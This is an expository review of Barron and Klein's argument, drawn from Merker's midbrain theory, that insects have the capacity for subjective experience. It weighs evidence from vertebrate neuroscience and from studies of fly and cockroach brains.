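# Barron and Klein's argument that insect brains support subjective experience

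## Merker's midbrain theory and the argument for insects

In 2016, Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, both then at Macquarie University in Australia, published an argument from neuroscience that insects are conscious in the most basic sense. Earlier debate about animal consciousness had mostly concerned mammals and other vertebrates, and most researchers assumed that invertebrates had no experiences. Barron and Klein started from a theory of vertebrate consciousness by Bjorn Merker, a neuroscientist based in Sweden, rather than from clever behaviour in bees or ants. Merker traced the basis of consciousness to old structures beneath the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and Barron and Klein argued that the insect brain performs the same functions as those structures.

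Barron and Klein (2016) gave the full biological case in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. Klein and Barron (2016) then summarised and extended it in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, published in a journal that prints replies. A first round of 19 commentaries followed, some supportive and some critical.

### Subjective experience, capacity and contents

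Klein and Barron use "subjective experience" to mean a basic awareness of the world, without reflection on that awareness. In a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, an animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal. The definition does not require higher-order thought (a thought about one's own mental state), self-awareness (awareness of oneself as a subject) or reportable access (the ability to report what one is experiencing).

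Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, uses the same minimal sense because even humans reflect on their own experience only some of the time, and they remain conscious when they don't. He illustrates the range with a four-step "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition, which begins with "This" and ends with "So this is I who am affected by this which is so", and he counts a creature on the first step as having subjective experience.

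Some philosophers deny that experience can occur without self-reflection, and for them the argument fails regardless of the evidence about insects. Klein and Barron think that most philosophers and scientists of consciousness accept the distinction between experience and self-reflection, and that it guards against taking the human mind as the standard. They also point out that the distinction does not establish their conclusion, since many people who accept it still exclude insects from the animals they consider capable of experience.

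The distinction between the capacity for subjective experience and its contents matters more for the later dispute. The capacity is the ability to have any experience at all, while the contents are whatever the animal experiences at a given moment, such as a colour, a smell or an ache. Someone who loses colour vision loses some contents but keeps the capacity. Klein and Barron accept that the human cortex strongly shapes contents, and they expect contents to vary widely between animal groups, but their claim about insects concerns only the capacity.

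In *Insect consciousness*, their reply to the commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) added the qualification that whether a brain with the capacity for subjective experience actually has experiences in a particular case may depend on many other structures.

### Merker's theory

Merker begins with a problem caused by movement. When an animal turns its eyes across a still scene, the image slides over the retina much as it would if the scene had moved. The animal has to separate changes it caused from changes in the world, which biologists call the reafference problem. It is worst for eyes that form images, because motion blurs the images. Vertebrates reduce the blur by rotating their eyes against the movement of the head, with quick resets in between. But once the eyes can turn in their sockets, a spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head or body, so what the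 animal sees no longer automatically lines up with what it hears and feels.

The solution is to combine the senses. The superior colliculus, the layered roof of the mammalian midbrain (called the tectum in other vertebrates), contains stacked maps of space from vision, hearing and touch, and also receives signals about eye position and balance. Klein and Barron add that correcting for self-motion once, in a combined model, takes less computation than correcting each sense separately, and is more accurate because each sense carries different evidence about how the body is moving.

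A moving animal must also choose what to do, because food, shelter and mates are rarely in the same place and it can usually do only one thing at a time. Merker divides the problem into motivation (which need is most pressing), target selection (which object to approach or avoid) and action selection (which movement to make). These decisions depend on one another. The best target for a hungry animal, for example, depends on where the food is and on the animal's posture, direction of travel and energy reserves. Merker calls this mutual dependence the "selection triangle". A brain can exploit it only if it brings needs, targets and possible movements together in a common framework where each can constrain the others.

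That is hard because signals about the world, the muscles and the state of the body arrive in different formats. Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain does it by simulating a model body inside a model world, using one system of spatial coordinates for both. In his account, the simulation holds the world steady against the animal's own movements, and the animal's current needs bias the whole simulation. He places the model world in the superior colliculus. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and other drives, and the neighbouring periaqueductal grey supply information about motivation. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select movements, supply information about actions. "Midbrain theory" is therefore shorthand, since the system includes connected structures outside the midbrain.

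In this scheme, the cortex is a late and very large contributor. Motor neurons all lie at or below the level of the midbrain, so everything the forebrain contributes to behaviour has to pass through a narrow stretch of brainstem. Merker concludes that the cortex could expand enormously and enrich the contents of experience while the older midbrain system continued to do the final integration.

So far the theory concerns the control of behaviour. Merker brings in experience through the coordinate system, which needs an origin. He places the origin in the head of the model body and suggests that this is the position people occupy when they are conscious. They perceive objects from this vantage point but never perceive the vantage point itself as an object, much as an eye cannot see itself. Feelings, on this account, are needs that have become relevant to what the animal should do next. His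 example is breathing, which goes unnoticed while blood gases stay in their normal range. When they leave that range, the animal panics, because it may then have to clear an airway or get out of a pit.

This model and ordinary experience have a similar structure. Both include a body inside a world, a single point of view, and feelings that push towards action. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not establish that anything with this structure has experience. Merker supports that further claim with clinical evidence, chiefly from children born with almost no cortex.

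### The argument and the mapping

Barron and Klein's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and connected subcortical structures combine information about space, bodily needs, past experience and movement in one model of the animal in its surroundings, and this processing suffices for the capacity for subjective experience.
2. The insect brain does the same kind of processing.
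3. So insects have the capacity for subjective experience.

Two critics of the argument reconstruct it in nearly the same way. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, puts "probably" into the conclusion. Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, grants that the argument would be strong if its premises were true, but attacks the claim that midbrain processing suffices for subjective experience.

The list leaves out another assumption, that the type of processing matters regardless of the tissue that carries it out. Klein and Barron rely on it openly, reasoning that if humans and insects do not differ fundamentally in the type of processing, they cannot differ in whether they have the capacity for subjective experience. Many of their commentators also describe consciousness in functional or computational terms. The assumption is open to dispute, however. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*,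 notes that current theories disagree about whether consciousness requires specific neural structures or can arise in different ones.

For Klein and Barron, the integration that matters is a continuing connection between perception, the sensing of bodily states, memory and feedback from movement. They reject the view, which they associate with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, that integration as such produces consciousness.

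The comparison is a functional analogy between the whole insect brain and one part of the vertebrate brain, although the two brains look nothing alike. It refers to the protocerebrum, a large region of the insect brain where signals from the senses, the central complex and the mushroom bodies converge before producing movement.

| What the structures do | Vertebrate brain | Insect brain |
|---|---|---|
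| Locate the moving animal in space, using several senses | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Update responses to stimuli in the light of experience | Memory-related sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Adjust behaviour to hunger, arousal and other bodily states | Nuclei of the hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Settle the competition between possible actions | Basal ganglia | Competitive processing in the protocerebrum |

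A honey bee has fewer than a million neurons in its brain, a mouse 68 million and a human 86 billion. The human nucleus accumbens, one part of the reward system, is larger than an entire bee brain, while the bee does comparable work with a few widely branching neurons. Klein and Barron hold that the number of neurons matters only where it affects functional organisation. Merker agrees, and compares this to DNA copying, which works the same way on a short strand as on one millions of units long. More neurons might allow finer or more elaborate experiences without being needed for the capacity to have them.

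Merker had earlier left insects out, describing their nervous system in 2007 as decentralised, with much of the control of movement in ganglia along the body. He noted that an ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform complex behaviours if suitably stimulated. Klein and Barron call this picture outdated, citing experiments in which small lesions near the central complex abolish an insect's control of its own behaviour. In *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker (2016) largely changed his mind, writing that their review goes a long way towards making structures on the midline of the insect brain plausible candidates for a first-person interface. But he said it remained to be tested whether the relevant streams of information meet in a single coordinate space centred on the animal. This test is more demanding than finding a counterpart for each vertebrate structure, since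 a brain could contain every item in the right-hand column of the table without joining them in the way the theory requires.

### A Cambrian origin

If the processing is enough for experience, then experience is roughly as old as the brain structures that carry it out. Barron and Klein trace the origin of experience to the Cambrian, the period from about 540 to 485 million years ago when many of the main animal groups first appear as fossils.

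Lampreys, which are jawless fish from a very old lineage, have all the key parts of the vertebrate control system. The Cambrian animal *Haikouichthys* seems to have been an active, fish-like swimmer with large image-forming eyes, and may have had similar structures. Crustaceans and arachnids have structures that share an origin with the insect central complex, so some version of it almost certainly existed before those groups separated. Some Cambrian arthropod fossils also preserve brains that resemble those of living insects and crustaceans. These findings are evidence about the age of the brain structures, and they indicate the age of experience only if such structures support it.

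Researchers have not settled whether the two lineages inherited the system from a common ancestor. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in 2013 that the central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia share a deep ancestry. They returned to the comparison in 2015, with Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*. The table instead pairs the central complex with the superior colliculus. The two pairings are compatible, because a structure can share ancestry with one structure and function like another, but the difference shows that the functional mapping is only loosely tied to descent.

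Søvik and Perry (2016), in *The evolutionary history of consciousness*, reasoned that if sentience had a single origin, the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates would have been sentient, and many of its descendants would since have lost the trait, because most animal phyla in that branch have no comparable integration centres. They think the evidence favours independent evolution. They suggest studying extremely miniaturised insects that have lost most of their brain tissue, to find out whether the same integration survives. The argument for insects can hold whether sentience evolved once or several times, because it depends on what the structures do now.

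### From function to experience

A critic can accept every row of the table and still deny that insects experience anything. Allen-Hermanson had earlier proposed that bees might be "natural zombies", animals that perform the relevant functions without awareness. He compared them to people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to objects they say they cannot see. He later worried that insects resembled these patients only in crude behaviour. Klein and Barron, he observed, may have resolved that worry, because if the insect brain really works like the vertebrate midbrain, the resemblance extends beyond behaviour and counts against insect experience.

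Klein and Barron answer with the distinction between the capacity for experience and its contents. Damage to the visual cortex removes a category of contents from a person who is still conscious, and they take no position on whether subcortical structures alone suffice for any particular visual experience in humans. The answer is consistent, but it seems to leave unexplained where an insect's contents come from. A person with blindsight has plenty of other contents and much working cortex to help supply them. An insect has no cortex, so either its brain supplies contents without one or it has a capacity that it never exercises. In a mostly supportive 2016 commentary, Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg suggested that subcortical structures originally generated contents and that the cortex took over this function in mammals. Klein and Barron think the idea is worth exploring, though nobody has established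 it.

Hill argues that abolishing consciousness by interfering with the midbrain could show only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, had made a related objection to Merker, that the midbrain's reticular system is crucial for being awake, but being awake is not the same as phenomenal consciousness. Hill adds that the cortex also integrates the senses, so integration does not single out the midbrain. He also doubts that what is called planning and evaluating in bees is close enough to the complex human activities that conscious experience supports.

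Merker proposes that the integrated model would evolve because it saves energy. He recognises that the central difficulty is explaining why such a model must be experienced to be useful. Saving energy does not obviously explain this, since an unconscious model with the same layout would save just as much. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, reports that critics often make this point by imagining a robot that matches the insect's abilities but that nobody would call conscious.

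Klein and Barron reply to the general form of this worry by calling themselves "Type-C materialists", a label from the philosopher David Chalmers. They accept that there now appears to be a gap between any description of brain function and experience, but they expect science to close it. They compare the situation to the study of life before modern physiology, when the gap between living and non-living matter looked just as wide. This states their position but does little to refute the zombie hypothesis, and they say they have little to add on the matter. When they restated the theory in *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) said outright that they assume, and do not derive, that certain brain activity is sufficient for consciousness. The bare possibility of function without experience is no special problem for insects, because it applies equally to theories that place consciousness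 in the cortex and to every animal other than oneself. Objections have more force when they give a particular reason to think midbrain-like processing is not enough for experience.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) give such a reason in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. They hold that a brain experiences a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this awareness requires a specialised hierarchy of internal models. Klein and Barron had already answered an earlier version from Brian Key, who wrote of "observer" networks that monitor the rest of the brain. They thought this came uncomfortably close to positing a second brain inside the first. They added that if these networks are just circuits that summarise sensory signals and feed back on them, insects have them. The 2021 requirement is more specific, so this reply does not refute it.

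The final objection concerns the burden of proof. It relies on Morgan's Canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, under which researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" psychological process if a "lower" one will do. If information processing alone accounts for what bees do, the objection runs, there is no reason to add experience. Klein and Barron reply that the Canon applies only if experience is one of the higher processes, which is the point in dispute. They think experience is ancient and widespread. They add that Morgan himself, in the 1903 edition of his book, allowed appeals to higher processes where there is independent evidence for them, and they take their comparison of brains to be such evidence. The first reply seems right, and it removes the presumption against insects. The second is only as strong as the evidence that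 subcortical processing is enough for experience in vertebrates.

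## Evidence from vertebrate brains: does the midbrain suffice?

Merker's theory grew out of epilepsy surgery. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while patients stayed awake and talked. In 1954 Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed 750 such operations. Merker recounts that removing even large areas of cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness, though patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information.

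Penfield and Jasper also studied absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness in which a person stares blankly and then carries on as before. These seizures start in both halves of the brain at once, which suggested a central source. When Penfield and Jasper stimulated the cortex, they accidentally set off every other type of seizure but never produced the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure. They concluded that the upper brainstem completes the integration on which consciousness depends.

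The operations show that consciousness does not depend on any one of the pieces of cortex removed. It might still depend on having enough cortex, since even a patient who loses a whole hemisphere keeps the other. Penfield and Jasper themselves denied that the brainstem system worked independently of the cortex. The seizure evidence has also weakened because, as Merker acknowledges, later research found that absence seizures can begin in the cortex.

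Massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state, sleeping and waking but showing no sign of awareness. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. Klein and Barron likewise say that when cortical damage eliminates experience, it does so by affecting subcortical structures. They may be right, but this reply could explain away almost any result from adults with large cortical injuries. Brains that have developed or recovered without a cortex provide a better test.

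### Animals without a cortex

Researchers have removed the cortex from rats and cats, some newborn and some adult. Merker reviews the results but does not give the number of animals. After recovery, rats without a cortex stand, climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves, and a casual observer would not distinguish them from intact rats in an ordinary cage. They also perform as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Females that lost the cortex at birth can raise pups, though their maternal care is deficient in some ways. Cats that lost the cortex in infancy can find their way by sight and solve a visual discrimination task in a maze.

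These animals have deficits, including in skilled movement and parts of their mating behaviour. But the experiments show that subcortical structures can organise flexible, motivated behaviour, which is the part of Merker's theory about control. It is harder to settle whether the animals experience anything.

Key and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a nineteenth-century dispute about frogs. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw headless frogs move restlessly and pull away when touched, and inferred that they felt discomfort. By that reasoning, the spinal cord alone would be enough for feeling. Friedrich Goltz removed only the forebrain and found that the frogs sat motionless and ignored prey even when starved. He argued that the lack of a response might indicate a lack of experience, but that a response did not prove that the frog felt anything.

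Merker accepts much of this, writing that behaviour can never conclusively separate conscious from unconscious creatures and that the distinction depends on whether a creature has a working neural mechanism of consciousness. The animal studies are therefore weaker support than they first appear. They show that the proposed mechanism still works without a cortex, but they don't show that it produces experience.

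### Children with hydranencephaly

Children with hydranencephaly are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres, often because a stroke in the womb destroyed the tissue. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem is usually intact. Many die in infancy, but with good care some live for years or even decades. Doctors have routinely classed them as vegetative.

Merker joined an online support group for their families in 2003 and read more than 26,000 messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World, where he observed children aged between ten months and five years and recorded four hours of video. The children turned towards sounds and striking sights, smiled and laughed, cried or arched their backs when upset, and responded differently to familiar people. They preferred particular toys or tunes, and a few kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise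 or worked switches to start a toy. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues had assessed four other children with the condition and judged them all conscious by ordinary neurological standards.

Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded impressions of only five children, without analysing their brain images or running quantitative tests. They add that some cortex usually remains, and that a young brain can reorganise after early damage. The small number matters less than it seems, because one clear case of experience without a cortex would be enough. But Merker did not establish that any of the five children lacked a working cortex, which a clear case would require.

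Merker argues that remnants of cortex do not explain how children with hydranencephaly respond to their surroundings. The surviving tissue often includes part of the visual cortex and rarely any auditory cortex, yet these children generally hear better than they see, which brainstem hearing pathways explain well. This pattern suggests that auditory cortex does not produce their responses to sound, but the remaining cortex could still contribute to their experience. Merker called his account preliminary. Allen-Hermanson is willing to believe that some of the children are aware, but he doubts that informal observation can show that a particular child has no cortical resources. He considers the evidence "hugely oversold" as support for the argument about insects.

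In a case from 1926, surviving cortex could not explain the patient's behaviour. The neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl who smiled in a recognisably human way. Her thalamus, the relay structure beneath the cortex, did not function, and an examination after her death found no neural tissue above it. But a smile may not require experience. Key and colleagues cite the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who noted that many reactions occur even in children who lack both cortex and midbrain.

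Merker gives more weight to absence seizures in children with hydranencephaly. Parents can tell when a child has gone blank and when the child "is back". If the seizures interrupt consciousness, the children must be conscious before them. However, a seizure could also interrupt unconscious control of behaviour, which would look much the same from outside.

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, has also spent time with such children. In Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, he argues that there is the same evidence that they feel things as there is for dogs and cats. The cases are not quite equal, because dogs and cats have a cortex, so a sceptic can cite their brains as well as their behaviour as evidence of feeling. Still, the observations count strongly against assuming that these children are unaware, which matters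 for their care. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief during invasive procedures.

### Waking from anaesthesia

Researchers can use anaesthesia to switch consciousness off and on in a healthy brain. In *Returning from oblivion*, Långsjö, Alkire and colleagues (2012) used anaesthetics to change volunteers' level of consciousness and measured their brain activity with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer. As volunteers regained consciousness, activity rose in the brainstem, the thalamus and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the hemispheres. The scans published with Medical Xpress' *Primitive consciousness emerges first as you awaken from anesthesia* (2012) show no evident increase on the outer surface of the cortex.

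Barron and Klein cite the study as evidence that consciousness returns when subcortical structures re-engage. Allen-Hermanson points out that the anterior cingulate is part of the cortex, and that the researchers included activity there, and in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, in the minimum needed for a conscious state to emerge. Klein and Barron reply that the researchers wrote that "only minimal" cortical activity is needed at this stage, before the full recovery that rich experience requires. They add that damage to the anterior cingulate on one side usually disturbs emotion without eliminating consciousness. Damage on both sides can leave patients mute and almost motionless, but there is substantial evidence that they remain conscious.

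So the anterior cingulate may well be dispensable, but this does not show that the whole cortex is. PET comparisons also show where activity rose between two states, so a region that did not change may still have been active in both.

*Foundations of Human Consciousness*, published in 2021, gives a further reason for caution. It reports two PET experiments on healthy men, 39 under anaesthesia and 37 during sleep or after sleep deprivation. The researchers woke them from an unresponsive state and immediately asked what they had been experiencing. Most had been having experiences of some kind. The scans differed between responsive and unresponsive states in the thalamus, the cingulate cortices and the angular gyri in the parietal cortex. If unresponsive people are often conscious, a scan taken as someone starts to respond may show the brain reconnecting with its surroundings rather than regaining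 the capacity for experience.

The pattern of returning activity also varies between studies. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* describes people recovering from the sedative dexmedetomidine with no increase in blood flow to any brain region. The researchers suggest that connections between regions recover before blood flow does. The anaesthesia studies support a central role for the thalamus and brainstem in restoring consciousness, which few neuroscientists dispute. None of them isolates the subcortex from the cortex, so they cannot show that the subcortex is sufficient for consciousness.

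### The superior colliculus and blindsight

Merker's account gives the superior colliculus a central place, so removing it tests that account. Key and colleagues report that removing it in rodents and primates only modestly affects visual consciousness, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex blinds people. Damage to areas further along the cortical pathway can abolish colour vision. They also describe monkeys that went blind after surgeons removed large areas of cortex but left the visual cortex intact. The monkeys began to regain visual behaviour within months, and became permanently blind only when the surgeons also removed part of the frontal lobe.

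The colliculus result shows that the structure is not necessary for visual experience. Barron and Klein's premise requires only that the midbrain be sufficient for experience, which it could be even if another system were too. Merker's midbrain system also has other parts, and Klein and Barron leave open which of them matter most. But Merker predicted more specifically that one conscious content never replaces another without the involvement of the system centred on the colliculus. An imaging study of an audiovisual illusion fits this prediction, since the colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion, even though the stimuli were the same. That central role is hard to reconcile with animals that still see after losing the colliculus. The objection therefore weakens Merker's placement of the model world in the colliculus more than it weakens the broader claim about subcortical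 integration.

Blindsight is a more direct counterexample. When asked to guess about objects in the blind part of their visual field, people with blindsight do better than chance. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, notes that the information still reaches the midbrain, while experience seems to vary with processing in the cortex. If midbrain processing of a stimulus were enough to make it conscious, these patients should see it.

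Merker questions whether blindsight patients really see nothing in their blind field. A much-studied patient known as GY said for years that he was aware of "something" there, but that it was not visual. When researchers asked him to match this experience to artificial images shown in his good field, he picked a distinctly visual one. Merker concludes that verbal reports can mislead even in careful experiments, and that researchers should run the matching test on other patients before drawing conclusions from blindsight.

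This helps less than it might, because GY's experience could still be cortical. Allen-Hermanson points out that when patients report a bare awareness of something (often called type 2 blindsight), surviving islands of primary visual cortex or other visual areas may produce it. Birch adds that treating blindsight as degraded conscious vision remains a minority position.

Klein and Barron rely instead on the distinction between the capacity for experience and its contents. Given this distinction, blindness from losing part of the cortex does not show that the cortex must supply the capacity. The same reasoning applies equally well to the blind monkeys. A narrower objection is that, on the majority reading of blindsight, the adult human midbrain can process a stimulus and guide action towards it without any experience of that stimulus. So midbrain processing does not automatically produce contents,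 whatever the midbrain contributes to the capacity.

### Losing a cortex and never having one

Klein and Barron also argue that an animal with a damaged cortex is not equivalent to one that never had a cortex. A mammal's brain develops around its cortex, and removing the cortex may disable circuits that would have worked well in a brain built without it. They connect this with Mallatt and Feinberg's suggestion that the mammalian cortex took over older subcortical functions. If so, people could depend on the cortex for conscious experience while fish and insects managed without one.

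The suggestion would make most of the human evidence against the conclusion about insects irrelevant, along with much of the human evidence for it. If the cortex took over these functions, the midbrain of a living mammal may no longer suffice for experience, and studies of mammals cannot establish that the ancestral midbrain once did. Birch raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that processing which stays in the background in humans might register in experience in other animals. Birch considers the proposal a fair speculation but is not sure what evidence could support it.

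Hydranencephaly is the closest human case to a brain that never had a cortex, because the loss usually happens before birth. It therefore remains the most important evidence for the first premise, so the missing brain scans and behavioural tests are a serious gap.

### How widely researchers accept the theory

Most consciousness researchers still place experience in the cortex. In 2016, Key, Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman published a letter rejecting Barron and Klein's argument. In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, published the same year, Key wrote that no scientifically plausible theory puts experience in the midbrain. That is too strong, since the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Antonio Damasio had also defended subcortical accounts of feeling. However, Damasio's case relied heavily on Merker's descriptions of children with hydranencephaly, so it is not fully independent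 of Merker's. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a 2020 review, calls the brainstem hypothesis "a distinctly minority view" but adds that the evidence does not rule it out. More researchers think the upper brainstem enables the cortex to produce experience but does not produce it itself.

The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth gave subcortical ideas one sentence in a sidebar when they reviewed theories of consciousness in 2022. Bayne thinks the discussion has widened since then, Scientific American reports. Seth still leans towards a cortical basis for consciousness, but would not be very surprised if the subcortex fully supported some basic forms of it.

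Solms thinks the field was wrong to concentrate on vision, which can clearly occur without awareness, and should have started with feelings. Evidence about pain gives this view some support. In *Where is pain in the brain?*, a reply to Key's work on fish, the pain researcher Marshall Devor points out that removing the main cortical areas for bodily sensation does not abolish pain. Stimulating the cortical areas associated with pain rarely causes it, and epileptic seizures almost never begin with it. This is evidence against a particular cortical location for pain, but it does not establish a subcortical one, because other cortical areas might still be responsible.

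Transcranial focused ultrasound, a newer method that can stimulate structures deep in the brain from outside the skull, may allow a better test. Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Matthias Michel, a philosopher there, disagree about where consciousness arises but co-wrote a paper proposing this approach. Michel thinks even the experience of a dim light needs something like a cortex, but he has said he might change his mind if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage felt it again during subcortical stimulation.

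## Evidence from insect brains: recordings, lesions and wiring

Barron and Klein's second premise is that the insect brain does the same kind of processing as the vertebrate midbrain. It is easier to test than the first because it is not about experience. Much of the best evidence comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Researchers can make chosen types of neuron glow when active, or switch them on and off with light. Several teams have also produced connectomes, maps of the connections between nearly all the neurons in a fly's brain.

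### A compass that works in the dark

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that turned as the fly turned. They recorded from neurons that tile the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the central complex. A single "bump" of activity moved around the ring and tracked the fly's heading relative to landmarks on the display. In darkness, signals from the fly's own movement kept the bump following its turns.

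A fly standing still in the dark has neither kind of cue, yet the bump persisted. Over pauses averaging 6.7 seconds, the heading estimate changed by about 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of about 44 degrees, so it had no consistent drift but often shifted a long way in a single pause. Kopel reanalysed 445 of these pauses in *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) and found that the bump restarted in an unrelated position about one time in ten. Kopel estimates that the signal still keeps about one bit of information, roughly enough to narrow the heading to half the circle, for 7 to 11 seconds.

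The central complex combines vision with self-motion to track the insect's heading, and it retains that heading when both inputs are missing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insects only react to current stimuli. But a heading is a single angle, and Merker's theory requires a model that also includes objects, needs and possible actions.

### Correcting for the fly's own turns

Other recordings bear on the reafference problem. When an animal moves, its brain can use an internal copy of the movement command to cancel the sensory feedback from the movement. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe this "efference copy" as part of how animals tell self from other.

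In *Cellular evidence for efference copy in Drosophila visuomotor processing*, Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon (2015) recorded from single visual neurons in tethered, flying flies. During rapid turns, these neurons received movement-related signals with the right sign and timing to suppress their response to the image sweeping across the eye. The timing supported an internal prediction as the source in cells that respond to motion across the whole scene, but the signals in cells that respond to small objects could have been feedback from the body.

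Klein and Barron cite this study's efference-copy recordings as evidence that insects can factor out their own turns. The recordings support that claim, but they are not evidence for a single central solution. The recorded neurons belong to the visual system, so the correction happens within one sense and not in the combined model that Klein and Barron consider more efficient. The heading system does combine vision with self-motion, so flies seem to handle the problem in more than one place.

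### Wasp venom and headless flies

Merker's 2007 view that insects lack central integration came from Jennifer Altman and Jenny Kien. In their 1989 model, the head collects sensory information while ganglia along the body select actions locally. Klein and Barron trace the model to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built walking robots from layers of simple controllers with no central planner.

Their main evidence against it is the effect of the parasitic jewel wasp's venom on cockroaches. *Wasp voodoo rituals, venom-cocktails, and the zombification of cockroach hosts* (Libersat and Gal, 2014) reviews how the wasp stings a cockroach in the head and injects venom in and around the central complex. For days afterwards the cockroach hardly ever starts walking on its own, and the wasp can lead it by an antenna to a burrow, where the wasp's larva eats it. The cockroach can still turn itself upright,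 and can swim or fly if provoked.

Klein and Barron write that small lesions near the central complex can "completely incapacitate" an insect. That overstates the result, since the stung cockroach loses the drive to walk but can still make many movements. The wasp also stings a second nerve centre in the head, the subesophageal ganglion, so the effect cannot be attributed to the central complex alone.

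Insects can perform some actions without the brain. Key and colleagues report that male flies decapitated during mating continue copulating and then groom themselves normally. Fly larvae can roll away from a harmful stimulus without using the brain. However, the brain affects when these actions occur. About 40 neurons in the male fly's brain control whether mating begins, and their sensitivity to signals from females drops for several days after mating.

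These findings fit the view that the nerve cord produces movements and the brain helps to decide which ones to start, much as the spinal cord and brain do in vertebrates. Altman and Kien's model was therefore wrong about selection, though largely right about execution, and Merker had good reason to change his mind. But a brain could start and stop movements without building an integrated model, so the lesion results remove an objection to the second premise but don't show that it is true.

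### Is the insect brain too small?

Some researchers doubt that a brain as small as a honey bee's could support experience. According to Klein and Barron, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt hesitated to attribute experience to insects in their 2016 book for this reason. By 2020, Feinberg and Mallatt counted insects as capable of experience.

Merker calculates how few neurons a percept might need. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so everything a person sees with one eye, in black and white, amounts to about 164,000 pixels. In principle, the same number of neurons could represent it. That is more than the roughly 100,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain, but a fly's eye has only about 750 facets, so the fly needs a much smaller picture. The calculation gives a minimum because it leaves out the neurons needed to compute and use the picture.

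The fly's heading system, including its visual input, has about 600 to 700 neurons, so a small circuit can perform some of the functions the theory requires. Klein and Barron accept that larger brains are probably more precise and robust, with more room for memory and parallel processing. A low neuron count alone is a weak objection, because it does not show which necessary process a small brain cannot carry out.

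### Merker's coordinate test

The test Merker proposed in 2016 requires the signals that converge in the middle of the insect brain to share one egocentric (body-centred) coordinate system.

Two directly relevant studies, published together in 2022, concern the difference between the direction an animal faces and the direction it travels. A fly that faces north while sidestepping to its right is travelling east. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a signal for travelling direction in the fan-shaped body, another part of the central complex. The signal is allocentric, or world-centred, meaning that it tracks direction relative to external cues.

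The circuit works by adding vectors. Each of several groups of neurons represents a vector as a wave of activity across the fan-shaped body. The height of the wave gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the direction. The sum of two such waves is another wave of the same kind:

A₁cos(θ − φ₁) + A₂cos(θ − φ₂) = A cos(θ − φ)

Here θ is the position across the fan-shaped body, and A and φ are the length and direction of the sum of the two vectors. The neurons can therefore add vectors by adding their activity.

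In *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022) identified two types of neuron that combine body-centred signals about the fly's movement with its heading. Both types send signals to a third, which represents the fly's velocity in world-centred coordinates. Disrupting one of the first two types impaired walking flies' ability to track their position from their own movements.

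The signals are therefore combined in a common format, but in this circuit the format is world-centred, so the circuit fails Merker's test if the test is taken literally. The world-centred format also weakens the comparison between the central complex and the superior colliculus, which represents where things are relative to the eyes or body. The fly circuit's coding is closer to that of the mammalian head direction system, whose cells track heading relative to the surroundings.

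The result is less of a problem for the idea of a point of view, because a coordinate system can have world-centred axes and still have its origin at the animal. "Food lies north of here", for example, gives a world-centred direction from the animal's position. The fly also converts back to body-centred coordinates when it acts. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires and colleagues (2024) showed how neurons compare the fly's heading with a goal direction, both world-centred, and produce a signal to turn left or right. The fly brain therefore seems to translate between coordinate systems, whereas Merker described a single shared one.

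The test also concerns needs and values, for which there is less evidence. Key and colleagues describe experiments in which electric shocks activated neurons in the fan-shaped body. Inhibiting these neurons reduced flies' avoidance of shocks and of odours they had learned to associate with shocks. Information about harm and learned value therefore reaches the structure that computes travelling direction, but these experiments do not show whether this information enters the same coordinate system.

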